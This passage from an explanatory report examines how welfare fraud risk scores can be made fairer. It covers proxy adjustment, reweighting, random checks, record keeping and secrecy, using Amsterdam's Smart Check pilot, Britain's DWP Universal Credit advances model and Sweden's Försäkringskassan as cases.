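A developer can also try to keep the part of an area feature that predicts overpayments and remove the part that reveals ethnicity. Sometimes a coarser category is enough. For example, if an estate where 70% of claimants belong to group A shares a "poor neighbourhood" code with many other areas instead of having its own, the highest share of group A in any category falls to 40%.

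Sharma proposes a more elaborate version, an "adjuster", to go with the proxy test described earlier. It adds a correction to each person's value, calculated from that person's other inputs:

adjusted value = original value + correction

The developer trains the adjuster to make this sum as small as possible:

M² + λ × average of (correction)²

M is roughly the highest share of group members in any band of the adjusted feature. Sharma uses a smoothed version because training moves in tiny steps, while the ordinary share jumps whenever someone crosses between bands. The parameter λ sets the penalty for large corrections. A high λ leaves the feature almost unchanged, and a low one weakens it until it is little more useful than if it had been deleted. The developer needs ethnicity data only for training.

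On invented data, every feature that had failed the proxy test at a B of 19 passed after adjustment. Features that predicted the outcome well kept 68% to 90% of their contribution to the model's accuracy. For features that predicted little, the range was 39% to 137%, which is mostly noise.

Sharma also tried the adjuster on Californian census data, in a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. Sharma adjusted education, which had failed the proxy test for the category "some other race". One version of the adjuster cut that group's highest share from 29% to 16%, while education kept 77% of its value to the model. Random noise strong enough to bring the share below 20% removed all of that value. Education added little to begin with, since the chance that the model would rank a random high earner above a random low earner was 0.896 with it and 0.887 without it.

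An agency should be cautious about using the adjuster on an area feature, a use Sharma didn't test. Like the proxy test, the adjuster fails if the agency has estimated ethnicity from addresses. It also uses the other inputs to recover, on average, who belongs to the group, so two neighbours would get different values for the same street if their files suggested different ethnicities. That would be hard to explain to either of them. Sharma accepts that nobody has settled whether this use of ethnicity during development is legal.

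### Predicting something else

Developers often take for granted what a score predicts, although this choice can matter more than any input. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Emily Black and colleagues (2022) used American tax records from 2010 to 2014, including audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, to compare models that predict whether someone has underreported tax with models that predict how much. Predicting the amount moved audits substantially towards people with high incomes and raised more revenue. Standard techniques for making a model fairer reduced some of the differences between income groups, but performance fell steeply.

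In the worked example, suppose the average overpayment is €600 in poor neighbourhoods and €1,500 elsewhere. A check then recovers €60 on average in a poor neighbourhood and €75 elsewhere. If the score predicted the amount recovered, the agency would make every check outside the poor neighbourhoods. It would find half as many cases but recover €375,000 instead of €300,000, and it would pick people in group A for checks half as often as people in group B.

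The tax result may not carry over to benefits, because rich people can underreport more tax, while poor people usually receive the largest benefits. In the French family benefits score, which counts only overpayments of at least €600, large payments raise a household's risk score. An agency that switched from predicting cases to predicting sums could therefore check the poorest claimants more, so it has to test the change on its own files.

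The cost of checks can also undo the gain. The IRS audits many low-income taxpayers by letter, which is cheap, and Black and colleagues found that maximising the return on each dollar spent on audits could push the burden back towards them. A benefit agency that counts its own costs but not claimants' time and worry will similarly select more people it can check by post.

### Correcting for the group directly

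Reweighting changes how much each old file counts during training. The standard method takes the number of files a group would have with a given outcome if group and outcome were unrelated, and divides it by the actual number to get the weight of each file. In the worked example, 1,600 members of group A have an overpayment. At the overall rate of 6.5% there would be 1,300, so each of their files gets a weight of 0.81. The files of overpaid members of group B get a weight of 1.06.

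After this correction, the estimated risk falls from 10% to 9.6% in poor neighbourhoods and rises from 5% to 5.2% elsewhere. Poor neighbourhoods still rank first, so the agency checks the same people. Reweighting can have a larger effect on a score with many inputs, where small shifts move people across the cut-off, but it is hard to predict who will cross it.

Separate cut-offs close the gap. To check 5% of each group, the agency would pick 1,000 people from group A and 4,000 from group B, all in poor neighbourhoods. As with equalised false positive rates, neighbours with identical files would face very different chances of a check. This would be direct discrimination in Europe. European and British law allow some positive action to help disadvantaged groups, but investigating people because they belong to another group is unlikely to qualify. British data protection law would also forbid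 using ethnicity data gathered for equality monitoring to apply these cut-offs.

American law also restricts such changes. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out a promotion test for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case over the test.

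Using ethnicity data to choose between scores is safer, because everyone then faces the same formula and cut-off. The developer builds several versions that find about the same number of cases and picks the one with the smallest gap between ethnic groups. American lenders run such searches, and Sharma notes the argument that they need not adopt a fairer version that fails to meet their business objective.

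### Keeping some checks random

Suppose the agency selects 4,000 claimants for checks by irregular earnings and another 1,000 at random. Ignoring the few people whom both methods pick, it finds 865 cases instead of 1,000. Group A's selection rate falls from 1.88 to 1.68 times group B's, but the score itself is no fairer, because the ratio falls only because everyone has the same chance of a random check.

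The main benefit of random checks is that the agency learns how common overpayments are overall, including on streets never selected by the score. A thousand random checks would give the overall rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. With 250, the agency would lose only 34 cases, but the margin of error would be about 3 points.

Random checks are hard to defend in a budget meeting because they find little fraud and disturb people who aren't under suspicion. An agency should set the number of random checks before the year begins, so that managers can't cut them after a month in which the checks find little.

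### Amsterdam tries to do everything right

Amsterdam tried several of these changes in one project. The city had earlier used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated an applicant's neighbourhood, education, parenthood and gender as risk factors. In 2019 it started work on a replacement, Smart Check, to screen new welfare applications. The best account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model.

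Smart Check used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age. They also left out postcodes, because these can reveal ethnicity. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model in which staff can see how much each input added to the score. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

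According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, investigators had labelled more than half of those cases "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

The table gives the original model's results for people with and without Dutch nationality.

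| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants fared 1.3 times as badly as Dutch applicants on that measure and 1.7 times as badly on the third row, while Dutch applicants fared worse on the fourth. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data needed an investigation, against 47% of the Dutch ones, so the measures were bound to conflict. The city's measure also makes a model look better for a group with many real cases, because fewer of its members can be wrongly flagged.

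The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, even though it used neither nationality nor postcode. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city also tested its caseworkers, who had the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

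The developers reweighted the training data by nationality, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. Lighthouse Reports found that this also made the model less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not looked at. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that the correction could leave smaller overlapping groups, such as migrant women, worse off without anyone noticing.

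Smart Check also had opponents from the start. The Participation Council, a panel that includes welfare recipients, asked the city in March 2022 to stop, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city had already dropped some inputs, including age, in response to the council's criticism, but it went ahead with Smart Check.

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was no better at finding the applications that should have been flagged. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others, the reverse of the original bias.

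A higher cut-off could have fixed the excess flags, because the developers had trained the model on data full of positive cases. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and 15% of the men were wrongly flagged, a relative gap of 22% or more would appear about one time in 13 even with a model that treated the sexes alike. The city also had no caseworker screening to compare the model with, because the model had replaced it during the pilot.

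Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The project manager had wanted another 12 months of testing, but admitted that the city couldn't "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

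Amsterdam then went back to the caseworkers, although its own test had found them biased. A promised report on that bias has been postponed several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the return to the old process a decision in itself. He has a point, because the city was stricter with the model than with its staff. But the model was worth adopting only if it did better than the caseworkers, and it didn't do so in the pilot.

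### What to record, and whether staff follow the ranking

Amsterdam could learn this much because it had measured its caseworkers before the pilot. An agency that wants to judge its score later has to start recording before the first check. For each claim it needs:

- the score, the version of the model and the inputs as they stood that day
- the reason for the check, whether the score, the lottery, a tip or a member of staff
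- any high-scoring claim that staff skipped, and why
- the kind of check, and how long it delayed or stopped payments
- the finding, with mistakes, fraud and underpayments kept apart, and the sum
- the result of any appeal

Keeping the training data matters as well. When the reporters asked Amsterdam to rerun its tests, it couldn't reproduce the original split of the files into training and test sets.

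The reason for the check is the log entry most likely to expose a problem. The Dutch student finance agency found that most of the disparity arose after the profile had been applied. If inspectors in the worked example quietly began checking irregular earners in poor neighbourhoods first, this would be visible in the log, because group A would make up 40% of the people they checked instead of 32%, a gap very unlikely to arise by chance. The French family benefits fund's plan to track addresses should also reveal such habits.

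Amsterdam tried to stop staff from trusting the score too much. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national register of algorithms, describes a procedure in which one employee decided whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, a second investigated and a third made the decision. Staff could also send on applications that the model hadn't flagged. Registers also need to be kept up to date. Amsterdam's entry was last changed in September 2025, almost two years after the city stopped the pilot because of bias, but it still says the model treats groups more equally than the caseworkers did.

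The agency should decide in advance at what figures it would stop using the score or retrain it. In the example it makes about 417 checks a month, enough to measure a hit rate of 20% to within about four percentage points, so a fall to 15% would show within a month or two. For group A alone, with 133 checks a month, the margin is about seven points, so a quarterly figure would be more useful.

### Britain's model for benefit advances

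New claimants of Universal Credit who can't pay their bills before the first payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. DWP used to require a face-to-face appointment first. Since 2021, it has used a model to pick out the requests most likely to be fraudulent, and a member of staff then approves or declines each one.

The checking arrangements are better than at most agencies. Staff receive a mix of high-risk and randomly chosen requests, and they don't know which are which or that a model was involved. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment for the year to March 2025, reports that fraud was 2.9 times as common among high-risk requests as in the random sample. The median delay for people whose requests were approved after a referral was one day.

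The assessment also compares groups by how often they were referred and how often those referrals were correct, meaning that staff then declined the request.

| Group | Compared with | Chance of a referral | Chance that it was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
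| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP regards it as a good sign when both figures move in the same direction. It was content with the results for couples because staff see fewer of their requests and decline fewer of those they see. But if referrals of couples are correct only a quarter as often, the ministry ought to be worried, because the model is probably overrating the risk that couples pose and should refer them less.

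DWP objected to the results for claimants over 45 and for non-UK nationals, and promised to retrain the model. Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as likely to be correct as those of UK nationals, so the model treated the two groups equally by hit rate. But the share of non-UK nationals wrongly flagged, the measure Amsterdam chose, was about 2.3 times that of UK nationals. DWP points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so their requests may resemble those of honest members of a group.

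Age was the only protected characteristic DWP could test. It asks claimants about their ethnicity and other traits, but fewer than 70% of those the model referred had given a usable answer. The assessment has no comparison by region or neighbourhood, though DWP holds every claimant's address.

The model's results look modest relative to the size of the programme. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that DWP's most senior official put the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years. These came from about 7,000 requests that staff declined, or about 2,300 a year, out of 1.4 million advances. DWP didn't say whether the savings exceeded the cost of the model, and it credits its other controls with preventing much more fraud.

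It also hasn't published how many requests the model refers, so "2.9 times" is little help in judging the burden on honest people. If 1% of the random sample was fraudulent, staff would need about 80,000 referrals a year to decline 2,300, and nearly all the people referred would be honest. At 10%, they would need about 8,000.

### Checks on DWP in 2026

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit, looked into reports that the advances model disadvantaged some nationalities. It closed the case without further action in August 2026, according to *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026). DWP had shown IMA staff classified information during a site visit, and they were satisfied that the model does not use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor.

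That finding concerns the model's inputs, but a model can refer people of one nationality more often without using nationality, as Amsterdam's did. The IMA also concluded that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage. This is surprising given DWP's figure of 2.27, though EU citizens are only some of the non-UK nationals and may fare differently. The evidence is classified, so nobody else can check the IMA's conclusion.

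In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked DWP how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many referrals proved right, and the rates by protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister replied that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures. The statement may be literally true, because the advances model refers requests for payment to staff who decide whether to pay. But DWP had published comparisons by age the year before, and the minister didn't mention them.

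Less than a month later, on 18 November, The Independent reported that DWP was testing an AI model on live cases to choose Universal Credit claims for a Targeted Case Review. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that DWP uses these reviews to check whether someone is getting the right amount, too much or too little. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that DWP says staff will make all the decisions, and that researchers are concerned the model could put some claimants at a disadvantage.

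The assurance doesn't cover selection, which the model does. Being selected for a review of an existing claim is a burden, whatever staff decide. From the first day of the test, DWP could measure how that burden varies by region and neighbourhood.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

DWP's main reason for publishing so little is that fraudsters could use the information. In an earlier answer to MPs, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, it refused for this reason to release even its trial results. In its *Universal Credit Advances Model* record, filed in the government's register of algorithms in December 2025, DWP withholds the model's design, its data and how often it uses the model. Trendall counted 17 redacted fields.

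The argument is strongest for organised crime. A gang that invents claimants can choose every detail, including the address, so it would benefit from knowing which postcodes score low. Even the published ratios suggest posing as an ill British claimant of about 40. The argument is much weaker for people who make mistakes, because they aren't trying to avoid detection, and telling them which errors are common might prevent some. It is also weak for inputs that the agency gets from employers or other public bodies, since claimants can't easily change those. The French family benefits fund has published its code, and its hit rate over the next few years should show how much publication helps people cheat.

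Critics reply that secrecy also protects the agency. Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* criticised DWP for summarising its fairness analysis in a sentence and withholding the results. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* covered an earlier analysis, released under freedom of information rules with so much redacted that it didn't show which age groups the system wrongly targeted. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* says internal documents show disparities in several other pilot tools too.

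Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project says that someone who is refused a document under freedom of information law can complain to a regulator, but nobody can appeal against a redaction in the register of algorithms.

An agency can open a score to outside scrutiny without publishing everything. Amsterdam couldn't legally hand over applicants' files, so Lighthouse Reports wrote the tests, the city ran them on its own computers, and the reporters received only totals. This method relies on the agency to run the tests honestly, but it let outsiders ask their own questions, which the public could not do through the IMA's visit to DWP. An agency could also publish the list of inputs, the number of checks, the hit rates and the rates by group, and show the weights and data to an independent auditor who is free to publish the conclusions.

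Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency, used a model to choose which parents to investigate when they claimed a benefit for staying at home with a sick child. In 2018 the government's inspectorate for social insurance concluded that the model didn't treat people equally. The agency rejected the analysis and kept using the model.

In November 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published findings based on data from the inspectorate, because the agency wouldn't give them access to the model. The data covered investigations from 2017 and included a random sample, so the reporters could compare the people the model picked with those who had made mistakes. The model disproportionately picked women and people with a foreign background, a low income or no degree.

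The Swedish data protection authority opened an inspection in 2025, and the agency stopped using the model during the inspection. The authority then closed the case because the risk had ended, so it never ruled on whether the model had been lawful.
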